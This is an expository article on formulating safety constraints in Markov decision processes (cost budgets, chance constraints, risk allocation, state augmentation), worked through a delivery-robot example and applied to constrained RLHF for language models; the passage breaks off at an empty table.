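# Safety constraints as cost budgets, chance constraints, tail-risk limits and lexicographic priorities in Markov decision processes

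## The decision problem and a worked example

Reinforcement learning is a kind of machine learning in which an agent (the program or machine that makes the choices) tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards behaviour that earns more of it. Safe reinforcement learning also requires the agent to stay within a stated safety limit, such as a cap on how often a car may collide or on how much of a drug a treatment plan may deliver. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) lists applications in driving, medicine, finance, robotics and power grids. In each of these, somebody has to choose the form of the limit and how much risk to allow.

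The usual model of the task is a Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step the agent is in some *state*, such as a robot's position, speed and remaining battery, and takes an *action*. The next state is random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action, which is what "Markov" means. The agent also receives a reward, $r(s,a)$, for taking action $a$ in state $s$. The sequence of states and actions is a *trajectory*, and the rule by which the agent picks its actions is a *policy*, $\pi$. A policy can be deterministic, with one action for each state, or randomised, with a probability $\pi(a|s)$ of taking action $a$ in state $s$.

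Rewards arrive at different times, so the model needs a way of adding them up. Most work uses a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1: a reward that arrives $t$ steps from now counts for $\gamma^t$ of its face value. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 three steps ahead counts as 7.29 today. A policy's score is then its expected return,

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

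the discounted total averaged over all the trajectories that the policy can produce, each weighted by its probability. This average can hide a good deal. A policy that earns 8 every time has the same expected return as one that earns 10 on 98 runs in 100 and loses 90 on the other two.

### A delivery robot with three options

In this example, a delivery robot chooses once, at the start of each run, whether to stand still, take a long route or take a short one. With only one decision, no discounting is needed. The reward figures are totals for the run, whether or not the robot collides with something.

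| Option | Reward | Probability of a collision | Cost if a collision happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand still | 0 | 0 | none |
| Long route | 6 | 0.001 | 10 |
| Short route | 10 | 0.02 | 1 |

The long route might follow a road, where collisions are rare but serious, and the short route might pass through a crowded corridor, where they are more frequent but gentle. Cost measures the harm in its own units, which have no fixed conversion rate to reward. The robot may also randomise between options. If it chooses each of the two routes with probability 1/2, its expected reward is 8 and its collision probability is 0.0105.

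Which route is safer depends on the measure used. The short route is twenty times as likely to end in a collision, and its average harm per run (probability times cost) is 0.02, against 0.01 for the long route. But its worst possible cost is 1, compared with 10 on the long route.

### Why safety gets a signal of its own

One could drop the separate cost and deduct reward for collisions instead, but the size of the deduction is hard to choose. If each collision deducts $P$ points of reward, the short route is worth $10 - 0.02P$ on average, the long route $6 - 0.001P$, and standing still 0. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, uses a collision penalty of 100 as its illustration and warns that an agent may still accept the collision if it expects more reward elsewhere. The delivery robot does this at $P = 100$, where the short route is worth 8 and the long route 5.9. It switches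 to the long route once $P$ passes about 211 and stops moving once $P$ exceeds 6,000.

A safety requirement alone does not determine those thresholds. They also depend on the rewards and the collision probabilities, and the designer of a learning system usually does not know those probabilities in advance. If the reward for the short route rises from 10 to 20, the first threshold moves from 211 to 737, even if the acceptable number of collisions stays the same. This is the main argument of *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019), which proposed constraints as the standard way to state safety requirements. A designer cannot convert a safety specification into the correct penalty and check it before training. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too severe, the agent may learn nothing. *Evaluating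 Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) similarly argues that penalties are cumbersome to tune, and supports this with an experiment that varies the penalty size on a stabilisation task.

In the example that accompanied OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated environments for testing constrained agents, a self-driving car earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. With a constraint, the designer sets an acceptable collision rate instead of the size of the fine, and the training procedure raises or lowers the fine until the car meets that rate.

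For some requirements, no fixed penalty is correct. Suppose the robot may collide on at most one run in a hundred. Its best policy then takes the short route about 47% of the time and the long route otherwise, for an average reward of about 7.9. No value of $P$ makes this mixture the only optimal policy. The robot always takes the short route when $P$ is below a threshold near 211, and always takes the long route when $P$ is above it. Exactly at the threshold, every mixture of the two routes scores the same, including those that break the limit.

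Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, found the same difficulty in a monitoring task. An agent moves between a base and two regions. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region, and as much of the rest as possible at the base. The agent can solve the problem by choosing between its two available moves with a fair coin toss. No fixed weighting of the rewards guarantees a solution, because every weighting has an optimal deterministic policy, and a deterministic policy that leaves the base always heads for the same region. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) shows more generally that a constrained problem cannot always be rewritten as an ordinary MDP with the same states and actions. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) reaches a matching conclusion for a wider class of problems, as long as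 the reward function does not change over time.

These results count against a strong reading of the reward hypothesis, Richard Sutton's claim that maximising one accumulated reward captures everything we mean by goals, but they probably do not refute it outright. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) set out in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* to specify the conditions under which the claim holds, rather than simply affirm or refute it.

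Penalties can also be enough, if the requirement is never to fail and the agent can always avoid failing. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) works out how large the penalty must then be. In its model an agent that enters an unsafe state stays there and receives $-C$ at every later step. A bad action may take time to have its effect, so let $H^*$ be the largest number of steps before failure arrives. Until then the agent earns at most $r_{\max}$ per step, whereas an agent that stays safe earns at least $r_{\min}$ per step for ever. Comparing the two discounted totals gives

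$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H^*}} - r_{\max},$$

and for any such $C$ the optimal policy always takes safe actions. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, $C$ must exceed about 0.11 if $H^*$ is 10 and about 1.7 if it is 100. But the proof needs safe actions that lead to safe states with certainty. The delivery robot has only one of those, and a large enough penalty duly leaves it standing still.

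Penalties can express more than this if the agent keeps a running total of its costs. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) represents a wide variety of cost constraints by adding that total to the state, so that the penalty applies only to trajectories that exceed a limit. It still lists having to tune the penalty for each environment as a limitation. The case for a separate cost signal therefore seems to rest less on what penalties can express in principle than on whether the designer has to tune them.

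A more basic objection is that somebody must still define the cost. If the definition leaves out a kind of harm, the agent can satisfy its constraint and still do that harm, so the designer has moved the problem from the reward function to the cost function. Ray and colleagues accept that costs need specifying, but reply that methods for learning rewards from human judgements can also learn costs. They also conjecture, plausibly, that a list of prohibitions transfers between tasks better than a description of any one task, since a rule against hitting people applies whatever a robot is building.

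### The general form and where it came from

With reward and safety apart, the problem takes the form

$$\max_\pi \; J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(\pi) \le 0,$$

where $f$ measures how far a policy exceeds the safety limit. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use this template to organise seven versions of the condition, all of them limits on an expected cost or on the probability of a violation. A broader grouping has four members:

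- A *cost budget* keeps the expected total cost at or below a number $d$, and an MDP with one or more such budgets is a constrained MDP, or CMDP.
- A *chance constraint* keeps the probability of a violation at or below a number $\delta$.
- A limit on *conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, caps the average cost over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes.
- A *lexicographic objective* ranks policies on safety first and looks at reward only to break ties, so that only the safest available policies are eligible.

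Chance constraints come from 1950s operations research, well before anyone applied them to learning agents. Charnes and Cooper (1959), in *Chance-Constrained Programming*, presented a method for planning over time under uncertainty and illustrated it with an industrial example. They wrote in a later paper that the defining feature is that the plan may violate a constraint up to a specified probability. The standard reference on CMDPs is Altman's (1999) book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. In its setting, a single controller has several objectives, such as short delays, few losses and high throughput, and minimises one cost subject to limits on the others. Researchers later applied the same mathematics to safety in the sense of avoiding injury.

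### When no policy qualifies, or only poor ones do

A policy is *feasible* if it satisfies the constraint, and a constraint is feasible if at least one policy satisfies it. Suppose the robot's owner insists on a delivery every run, which removes the option of standing still. Then no policy can meet a limit on collision probability below 0.001, because the two routes have collision probabilities of 0.001 and 0.02, and any random mixture of them falls between those values. More training does not help either. Kushwaha and colleagues assume that the feasible set is not empty, which simplifies the theory but leaves practitioners to check that the assumption holds.

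If the robot is again allowed to stand still, every limit on collision probability is feasible, including zero, but strict limits leave little reward. At a limit of 0.0001, the best policy takes the long route on one run in ten and stands still on the other nine, for an average reward of 0.6. At a limit of zero, the robot never moves and earns nothing. The optimisation has worked correctly in both cases, and the reward is low because of the limit and the available options.

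An *overly conservative* policy gives up much more reward than the stated constraint requires. For example, the robot would be overly conservative if it stood still under a limit of 0.02, because it could take the short route every time and earn 10. A severe constraint can also make the robot stand still, so telling the two causes apart requires knowing the best reward attainable under the limit. A severe constraint can be addressed only by relaxing the limit or giving the robot a safer way to deliver, whereas a better training method may be enough to fix a poor policy.

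### The finished policy and the learning period

A robot that does not know the collision rates must learn them, most obviously by trying the routes. A thousand trial runs on the short route produce about twenty collisions on average, whatever policy the robot finally adopts. Safety during learning is therefore a separate requirement from safety of the finished policy. In their catalogue of algorithms, Wachi and colleagues record whether each one guarantees safety during training, after convergence, or both. A guarantee during training matters most when the learning happens somewhere dangerous, as in planetary exploration or medical treatment, and less in a simulator, where collisions hurt nobody.

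The two requirements also need different measurements. Ray and colleagues recommend reporting the final policy's reward and constraint satisfaction, along with the average cost over all of training. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) observes that many benchmark comparisons have reported only the final policy's return and cost. The discussion from here on concerns the final policy, beginning with a limit on its expected cost.

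## Limiting expected cost

Most work on safe reinforcement learning puts the limit on a policy's average cost. Wachi and colleagues describe this as one of the most popular formulations, and Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, still treat it as the typical one. Formally, a CMDP adds to an ordinary MDP a set of cost functions $c_1,\dots,c_m$ and a budget $d_i$ for each. Taking action $a$ in state $s$ incurs a cost $c_i(s,a)$, usually zero or more. A policy's expected total cost has the same form as its expected return,

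$$J_{c_i}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t c_i(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

and the problem is to maximise $J(\pi)$ subject to $J_{c_i}(\pi)\le d_i$ for every $i$. One cost might count collisions and another the battery charge used. Because each has its own budget, the robot cannot make up for extra collisions by saving electricity.

The discount factor shrinks later harm as well as later reward. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a collision 100 steps into a run counts about 0.37 times as much as one at the start, which is hard to defend if the cost represents injuries. Some papers therefore leave costs undiscounted. For example, *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) discounts rewards but simply sums costs.

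### From policies to a linear programme

Searching directly over policies is awkward, because a change of action in one state alters how often the agent reaches all the others. The standard way round this is to describe a policy by how often it uses each state and action. The *occupancy measure*

$$x(s,a) = \sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t \Pr(s_t=s,\,a_t=a)$$

is the expected discounted number of times that the agent is in state $s$ and takes action $a$. Each such occasion brings reward $r(s,a)$ and cost $c_i(s,a)$, so the totals are simple weighted sums:

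$$J(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\,r(s,a), \qquad J_{c_i}(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\,c_i(s,a).$$

Not every table of numbers $x(s,a)$ comes from a policy. The agent can be in a state only if it started there or arrived from somewhere, so the visits have to balance. If $\rho(s)$ is the probability of starting in $s$ and $P(s|s',a')$ the probability of moving there from $s'$ after action $a'$, then for every state

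$$\sum_a x(s,a)=\rho(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s|s',a')\,x(s',a').$$

These balance equations, the reward, the costs and the constraint $x(s,a)\ge 0$ are all linear in $x$, so the problem is a linear programme. Standard software solves it reliably when the model is known and the numbers of states and actions are moderate.

The last step is to turn the solution back into a policy. In each state, the agent takes each action with probability equal to its share of the visits to that state, $\pi(a|s)=x(s,a)/\sum_{a'}x(s,a')$. Tercan and Ozay (2025) note in *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* that the choice of action in states with no visits is arbitrary, because the agent never reaches them.

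Policies that look only at the current state can do as well as those that consult the history of the run. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018), a general treatment of the discounted case, relies on the fact that for any policy, some policy that looks only at the current state has the same occupancy measure, and therefore the same expected reward and expected costs.

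The scale of $x$ is easy to get wrong. Some works, including *Achieving Instance-dependent Sample Complexity for Constrained Markov Decision Process* (2024), multiply $x$ by $1-\gamma$ so that its entries sum to one. The budget then needs the same factor. Kushwaha and colleagues include the factor in their definition of $x$ but omit it from their formulas for reward and cost. With $\gamma=0.99$, using those formulas as written would allow a hundred times the intended cost.

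### Why the best policy may toss a coin

For the delivery robot the linear programme is tiny. There is one decision, so $x$ is just the probability of each option. With an expected cost of 0.01 on the long route and 0.02 on the short one, the problem is

$$\max\; 6x_{\text{long}}+10x_{\text{short}} \quad\text{subject to}\quad 0.01x_{\text{long}}+0.02x_{\text{short}}\le d,$$

where the probabilities of the three options, including standing still, sum to one.

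| Budget $d$ | Best policy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | Long route half the time, otherwise stand still | 3 |
| 0.01 | Always the long route | 6 |
| 0.015 | Each route half the time | 8 |
| 0.02 | Always the short route | 10 |

At $d=0.015$, the best deterministic policy is to take the long route, which gives a reward of 6 and leaves a third of the budget unused. Taking the short route on half the runs uses the rest and raises the expected reward by 2. The optimal expected reward rises by 600 per unit of budget below $d=0.01$ and by 400 per unit between 0.01 and 0.02. This rate is the *Lagrange multiplier* of the cost constraint.

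Kushwaha and colleagues associate randomised policies with problems that have several constraints, but the robot needs to randomise with only one. The linear programme also limits how much randomising is necessary. If it has a solution, it has one at a corner of the feasible region, where the number of non-zero entries of $x$ is at most the number of balance equations plus the number of budgets. Each state that the agent visits needs at least one action, so each budget can add at most one extra action, in one state. A CMDP with a thousand states and one budget thus has an optimal policy that chooses randomly between two actions in at most one state.

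Randomisation also rules out the usual method for tasks of fixed length, which is to solve the final step first and work backwards. *A Sample-Efficient Algorithm for Episodic Finite-Horizon MDP with Constraints* (2020) uses the linear programme for that reason. Working backwards would also require knowing how much of the budget remained for the final step, which depends on all the earlier steps.

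Someone responsible for safety may find the coin toss odd, because the guarantee covers the procedure as a whole and not each route the coin may select. At $d=0.015$ the robot meets its budget before the toss, but if the coin selects the short route, the expected cost is 0.02, which is over the limit.

### Why the starting state matters

In an ordinary MDP, one policy can be best from every starting state. This is no longer guaranteed under a cost budget, because the budget limits the average cost over starting states, so a policy can incur more cost from one state if it incurs less from another.

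Suppose that a locked door blocks the robot's short route on half of its runs, and the robot sees whether the door is locked before it sets off. The budget is still 0.015. When the door is locked, the robot takes the long route, at an expected cost of 0.01. The expected cost on the other runs can then be as high as 0.02, so the robot should take the short route every time the door is open. If the door were never locked, it should take the short route only half the time. The best behaviour when the door is open therefore depends on how often the door is locked, even though the robot's options at an open door are the same in both cases.

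A policy deployed with a different mix of starting states may therefore no longer be optimal, or may exceed its budget. Tercan and Ozay point out that a policy could take its starting state into account, but finding it would mean solving a separate problem for each start, which is impractical when there are many. They instead show how to reuse one solution. Its dual variables give an upper bound on the reward attainable from any other mix of starts, so a designer can estimate how much a new solution might gain before computing it. In their numerical comparison, this bound was the tightest of the three they tried.

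The dependence can vanish when the constraint concerns long-run average cost instead of a discounted total. *Learning in Markov Decision Processes under Constraints* (2020) gives the result for models in which every policy eventually settles into a single set of recurring states. *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (2026) proves a similar one for a system that can get from any state to any other. In that system, it is enough to make one random choice at the start and then follow a fixed pattern permanently, because the early steps do not affect an infinite average.

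### What an average permits

A budget of 0.01 allows the robot a collision of cost 1 on one run in a hundred, of cost 10 on one run in a thousand, or of cost 1,000 on one run in a hundred thousand. On the long route, one serious accident is averaged with 999 clean runs, so it counts the same under the constraint as frequent scratches with the same average cost.

The same offsetting happens within a run. Tomashevskiy notes that a policy can satisfy an expected budget and still produce isolated unsafe actions or short bursts of them. To prevent this, he divides the remaining budget by the number of steps left and blocks any action whose estimated cost exceeds the result, tightening the limit further in dense traffic. In four simulated driving tasks, the average collision rate was 0.7%, compared with 8.2% for a policy trained without any cost limit. The experiment did not measure how often a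 policy that met an expected budget would crash.

Some protection against rare events does follow from a limit on the average, through Markov's inequality. If a cost $Z$ is never negative and reaches at least $z$ with probability $p$, those occasions alone contribute at least $pz$ to its average. Hence

$$\Pr(Z\ge z)\le \frac{\mathbb{E}[Z]}{z}.$$

If every violation costs at least 1, an undiscounted budget of $d=\delta$ guarantees that the probability of any violation is at most $\delta$. Wachi and colleagues describe how researchers avoid working with this probability directly by limiting the expected number of visits to unsafe states. Such a budget is a *safe approximation* of the limit on probability, meaning a stricter constraint that is easier to work with and guarantees that the original is met.

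A limit on expected cost can be much stricter than the probability limit it guarantees. Suppose the robot's owner wants a collision probability of at most 0.001 and sets $d=0.001$ to guarantee it. The long route has an expected cost of 0.01, so the robot may take it on only 10% of runs, for an average reward of 0.6. The collision probability is then 0.0001, a tenth of what the owner was willing to accept. The robot could take the long route every time and still meet the probability limit, earning 6 instead of 0.6.

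The loss comes from the choice of cost. Markov's inequality is exact when the cost is always either zero or $z$, but a collision on the long route costs 10 and the owner has applied the inequality at 1. If every collision counted as 1, the budget of 0.001 would allow the long route on every run, but the constraint would not reflect how bad the collisions are. Even with a plain count, the bound is loose when violations cluster. A robot that rarely fails, but fails twenty times in a row when it does, has an expected count twenty times its probability of failure.

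Discounting also weakens the guarantee, because later violations count for less. With a discount factor of 0.99, a violation at step 200 counts as only 0.13 of a violation, so a budget on the discounted total allows about seven times as many violations around that step as the same budget without discounting.

### Where a budget fits

An expected-cost budget suits harms that add up, are roughly interchangeable, and recur often enough for the actual total to be close to the average. Examples include machine wear, energy bills and minor delays. A fleet that makes 100,000 deliveries a year by the long route can expect about 100 collisions and a total cost near 1,000, give or take about 200 in most years. One robot that makes 100 deliveries has an expected total cost of 1, but its actual cost is zero about nine times in ten and at least 10 otherwise.

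A limit on expected cost is poorly suited to harm that ends the activity or cannot be undone, because later runs without harm do not repair it. Whether such a limit suits a physical quantity can depend on why the quantity matters. Limiting average energy use makes sense if the concern is the electricity bill, but not if a drone will crash when its battery is empty, because landing one flight with spare charge does not make up for running out on another.

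### An average limit on harmful responses

Language models are a harder case, and researchers have applied the CMDP to them extensively. Developers usually fine-tune a model on human judgements using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a *reward model* learns to predict which they prefer, and training shifts the language model towards responses with high scores. A single score has to cover both helpfulness and harmlessness, which often conflict. For example, a refusal is harmless but doesn't help the user.

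In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) separated helpfulness from harmlessness. Crowdworkers ranked responses on each independently, and the researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a *cost model* on the harmlessness rankings. The cost model also learned from labels marking each response as safe or unsafe, so a positive cost means harmful and a negative cost means harmless. In CMDP terms, the prompt is the starting state and the response is what the agent does from there.

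Dai and colleagues wanted every response to have a cost of at most zero, but judged this too difficult to guarantee with reinforcement learning. They instead limited the average cost over prompts and responses, with an adjustable margin meant to control the probability of harmful output. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) gives the same reason for the relaxation, that a constraint covering every possible response is hard to enforce with a neural network.

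Over three rounds of training, the share of harmful responses on the evaluation prompts, as labelled by crowdworkers, fell from 53.08% for the original model, Alpaca-7B, to 2.45%. The constraint accounts for only part of this improvement, because from the second round on, researchers also attacked the model to find new prompts for training. Adjusting the weight on cost during training to meet the limit gave a better combination of helpfulness and harmlessness than any of seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. The cost is itself an estimate, and a cost model trained on data from all three rounds classified about 86% of test responses correctly as safe or unsafe.

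Markov's inequality does not apply here because the costs can be negative, so a very harmless response can offset a harmful one in the average. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* and illustrate it with two prompts whose responses cost −10 and 5. The average cost of −2.5 is well within the limit, but half of the responses are unsafe.

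After training with Safe RLHF, Llama3.2-3B had an average cost of −6.92, but the cost model rated only 76.74% of its responses safe. The paper's alternative counts harmless responses as zero instead of negative, so they cannot offset harmful ones. This raised the safe share to 91.46% and slightly improved helpfulness. An average of zero on this clipped cost would mean that practically every response was safe, but training did not reach it. GPT-4, judging responses to a partly different set of prompts, rated 68.60% of the alternative's responses safe, compared with 45.91% for Safe RLHF.

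A model can meet the cost limit on its training sample even though its true average cost is over the limit. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) address this problem in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*. Their method, HC-RLHF, sets some prompts aside, trains the model under a deliberately pessimistic version of the limit, and then uses the reserved prompts to compute an upper confidence bound on the average cost. If the bound is too high, the method returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model. A 95% guarantee means that the procedure has at most a 5% chance of returning a model whose *average* cost is over the limit. It does not mean that 95% of responses are harmless.

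*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) replaces the average cost with a comparison of the whole range of costs. Its method, RAD, ranks the costs of each model's responses from lowest to highest and compares the new model with a reference model rank by rank. The designer can put more weight on the worst ranks. With all the weight on the worst responses, the cost model rated 97% of RAD's responses safe, against 93% for Safe RLHF, although RAD's average cost was higher. Average cost therefore put the two models in the wrong order for anyone concerned with the number of harmful responses. This version of RAD won fewer comparisons on helpfulness, and with equal weight on all ranks RAD did no better than Safe RLHF on safety (92%). RAD's constraint counts only the ranks at which the new model improves, so the promised reduction in risk depends on the other ranks not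 getting worse.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) trades off reward against cost while the language model generates its response, leaving the model's weights unchanged. The experiments with Safe RLHF, clipped costs, HC-RLHF and RAD used models of at most about seven billion parameters, so it is uncertain how far their figures apply to much larger systems.

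Averaging over prompts gives the least protection against harmful responses to rare kinds of prompt. Suppose that 1% of prompts concern self-harm and that responses to all the others have an average cost of −7. The overall average exceeds zero only if responses to that 1% have an average cost above 693, so in practice the limit doesn't restrict them. The proportions can also change after training, as they did for the robot and its locked door, and a model that met the limit on one mixture of prompts may exceed it on another. A CMDP allows a separate budget for each category of prompt, which would stop harmless answers about cookery from offsetting harmful ones about self-harm, but each budget would still limit only the average cost within its category.

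## Limiting the probability of a violation

A chance constraint limits the probability that a requirement is violated, rather than the average harm. NASA used one for the two Mars Exploration Rovers. Before each landing, ground operators checked whether the probability of a safe landing was above a threshold, 91% for Spirit and 96% for Opportunity, to decide whether to correct the spacecraft's course. Ono, Pavone and colleagues (2014) give this example in *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration* and add that the people responsible for a space mission usually want an explicit limit on the probability of failure, not a penalty for failing.

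Such a limit can apply to three different events:

- A *per-step* constraint limits the probability of being in an unsafe state at each time taken separately: $\Pr(s_t \text{ unsafe})\le\delta$ for every $t$.
- A *joint* chance constraint limits the probability of entering an unsafe state at any time during the run: $\Pr(s_t \text{ unsafe for some } t\le T)\le\delta$.
- A *total-cost* chance constraint limits the probability that the run's accumulated cost exceeds $d$: $\Pr\big(\sum_t c(s_t,a_t)>d\big)\le\delta$. This is the same as capping the *value at risk*, or VaR, the cost level that a run exceeds with probability at most $\delta$.

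They can differ for the delivery robot even on a single trip. A collision on the short route costs exactly 1, so with $d=1$ that route never breaks the total-cost limit. The long route breaks it with probability 0.001. At $\delta=0.0005$, the total-cost constraint therefore permits the short route on every trip but the long route on only half. A joint constraint on collisions with the same $\delta$ permits the short route on only one trip in forty.

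### How small risks add up

If collisions on different trips are independent, a robot that takes the long route 1,000 times has a probability of at least one collision of

$$1-0.999^{1000}\approx 0.63.$$

A 1% limit over the robot's whole working life of 1,000 trips allows a collision probability of about 0.00001 per trip, a hundred times less than the risk on the long route. The robot can make only ten deliveries by that route. If it has not collided by then, it must stand still for the other 990 trips, so it earns 60 instead of 6,000.

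A per-step limit does not determine the probability of a violation over a whole run. If the probability of being unsafe is 0.001 at each of 1,000 steps, the probability of at least one violation can range from 0.001, if the same runs are unsafe at every step, to 1, if every run is unsafe at exactly one step.

A joint constraint may be impossible to meet for a system that runs indefinitely. In *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies*, Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2023) note that under mild assumptions the probability of staying safe forever is zero, which helps explain why per-step limits are popular for such systems. For tasks with a definite end, they argue that a guarantee on the whole run is usually more meaningful. That seems right for collisions, because a robot that is 99.9% safe in each second can still be likely to hit someone over a long run.

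### Dividing the allowance between steps

One way to guarantee a joint limit is the union bound, also called Boole's inequality. However the violations are related,

$$\Pr(\text{unsafe at some step})\le\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Pr(\text{unsafe at step }t).$$

A designer can therefore give each step its own limit $\delta_t$, and the joint limit holds as long as the step limits sum to at most $\delta$. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) uses this method, which engineers call *risk allocation*.

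The shares need not be equal. Suppose the robot has ten trips to make under a joint limit of 0.03 and must fix its routes in advance. Equal shares of 0.003 rule out the short route on every trip, so the robot earns 60. If one trip gets 0.02 and the other nine get 0.001 each, the shares add up to 0.029 and the robot earns 64.

Ono and colleagues let the optimiser divide the allowed risk among the steps. They limit the expected number of unsafe steps to $\delta$, the safe approximation described in the previous section. The planner applies the same penalty to every expected violation, so it takes risks where they improve the objective most. In a path-planning test with limits of 10%, 1% and 0.1%, the policies failed on 8.05%, 0.81% and 0.06% of 10,000 simulated runs. The last figure is rough because it represents only about six failures. The union bound explains only part of the gap between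 the failure rates and the limits, because the expected numbers of violations (0.087, 0.0095 and 0.0009) were also below the limits.

The same paper describes planning a landing on real Martian terrain to minimize the distance that the rover must later drive to reach its science targets. Reducing the tolerated probability of failure from 1% to 0.01% raised the expected drive only from 637.81 to 645.54 metres, or about 1.2%, because the planner could aim near a different science target with fewer obstacles around it. The delivery robot has no such alternative, which is why it achieves almost nothing under tight limits.

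How much the union bound overestimates risk depends on how often violations occur together. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) notes that the bound is exact when no two violations can happen together, and loosest when one violation implies all the others. It argues that a collision at one step does not usually imply collisions at other steps, so the gap is of order $\delta^2$ and very small for limits below 1%. For example, if a thousand possible violations are independent and each has probability 0.00001, the probability of at least one is 0.00995, close to the union bound of 0.01. But *Risk-Averse Trajectory Optimization via Sample Average Approximation* (2023) objects that the bound ignores correlations and grows more conservative as the number of time steps increases.

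Both positions are reasonable in some cases. Separate trips are close to independent, but successive moments of one trip are not, so the bound overcounts within a trip, as it did for the robot that failed twenty times in a row.

### Recording whether a violation has happened

The overcounting disappears if only the first violation in a run has a cost. The robot's position does not reveal whether a violation is the first, so the designer adds a flag $y_t$ to the state. It starts at 1 and drops permanently to 0 when the agent enters an unsafe state:

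$$y_{t+1}=\begin{cases}y_t & \text{if } s_{t+1}\text{ is safe}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The next flag depends only on the current flag and the next state, so the pair $(s_t,y_t)$ is the state of an ordinary MDP. At the end of a run, $y_T$ is 1 if the run was safe throughout and 0 if it was not. Its average is therefore exactly the probability of a safe run, and the joint chance constraint becomes

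$$\mathbb{E}[1-y_T]\le\delta.$$

This is a CMDP with a single undiscounted cost and a budget of $\delta$. Its only drawback is that it doubles the number of states. Schmid and colleagues use this construction for tasks of fixed length and show that an optimal policy needs to randomise only once, at the start, when it picks one of two deterministic policies to follow to the end. Both deterministic policies choose actions based on the state and the flag.

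*Solving Mission-Wide Chance-Constrained Optimal Control Using Dynamic Programming* (2022) had also enlarged the state to make problems with a mission-wide limit solvable. *Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming* (2024) uses a three-valued flag for tasks where the agent must both reach a target and avoid hazards. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) adds a second flag that equals 1 only when the first violation occurs, so that the cost can be summed over a run with no fixed end.

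The stricter limit on the number of violations is still used partly because it is easier to learn from. Chen and Paternain (2024), in *Generalized Constraint for Probabilistic Safe Reinforcement Learning*, explain that estimates of how a policy change affects the joint probability vary a great deal because they depend on the whole run. They propose a compromise that limits the expected number of windows of consecutive steps containing a violation. One-step windows give the union-bound budget, a window as long as the run gives the joint constraint, and any length in between also guarantees the joint limit. Policies can also be trained directly on the joint constraint, which Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) include in their formulation in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They ran policies trained with their method on a humanoid robot and a small drone, though the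 experiments did not meet all the assumptions behind their guarantees.

A constraint that counts only the first violation gives no protection after it. For example, the robot with a 1% limit over 1,000 trips makes ten trips by the long route and then parks for good if it hasn't collided. If it collides on one of those ten trips, the flag is already 0 and later collisions don't count towards the limit, so it earns the most by taking the short route on every remaining trip. This policy satisfies the limit and earns about 159 on average over the 1,000 trips, but about 99 of that comes from the 1% of cases in which the robot collides and then drives without restriction. A joint constraint therefore suits failures that end the activity. If the robot can continue after a collision, the designer should either take it out of service or set a separate budget for later collisions.

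### Keeping track of the remaining budget

A flag is not enough for a limit on total cost, because the danger of the next action depends on how much the run has already cost. The state must also include the remaining budget, $b$. Let $q_t(s,b)$ be the probability that the run will end over its limit, given that the agent is in state $s$ at time $t$ with $b$ left. For a policy that chooses $a=\pi_t(s,b)$,

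$$q_t(s,b)=\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\;q_{t+1}\big(s',\,b-\gamma^t c(s,a)\big).$$

The recursion works backwards from the final time $T$, where $q_T(s,b)$ is 1 if $b$ is negative and 0 otherwise. Lu and Yi (2026) use it for discounted costs in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, and setting $\gamma=1$ gives the undiscounted case. The recursion must include time because, later in the run, fewer steps remain and, with discounting, the same cost uses up less of the budget.

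Suppose the delivery robot makes two trips and their total cost must not exceed 1. A collision's cost is deducted from the budget at the end of the trip. With one trip left, the short route has no chance of breaking the limit if the budget is still 1, but a 0.02 chance if an earlier collision has used it up. The long route has a 0.001 chance in both cases. Suppose the robot takes the short route first, then takes it again if the budget is intact and takes the long route otherwise. The recursion gives a probability of $0.98\times 0+0.02\times 0.001=0.00002$ of exceeding the limit.

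| Plan for the two trips | Probability that total cost exceeds 1 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
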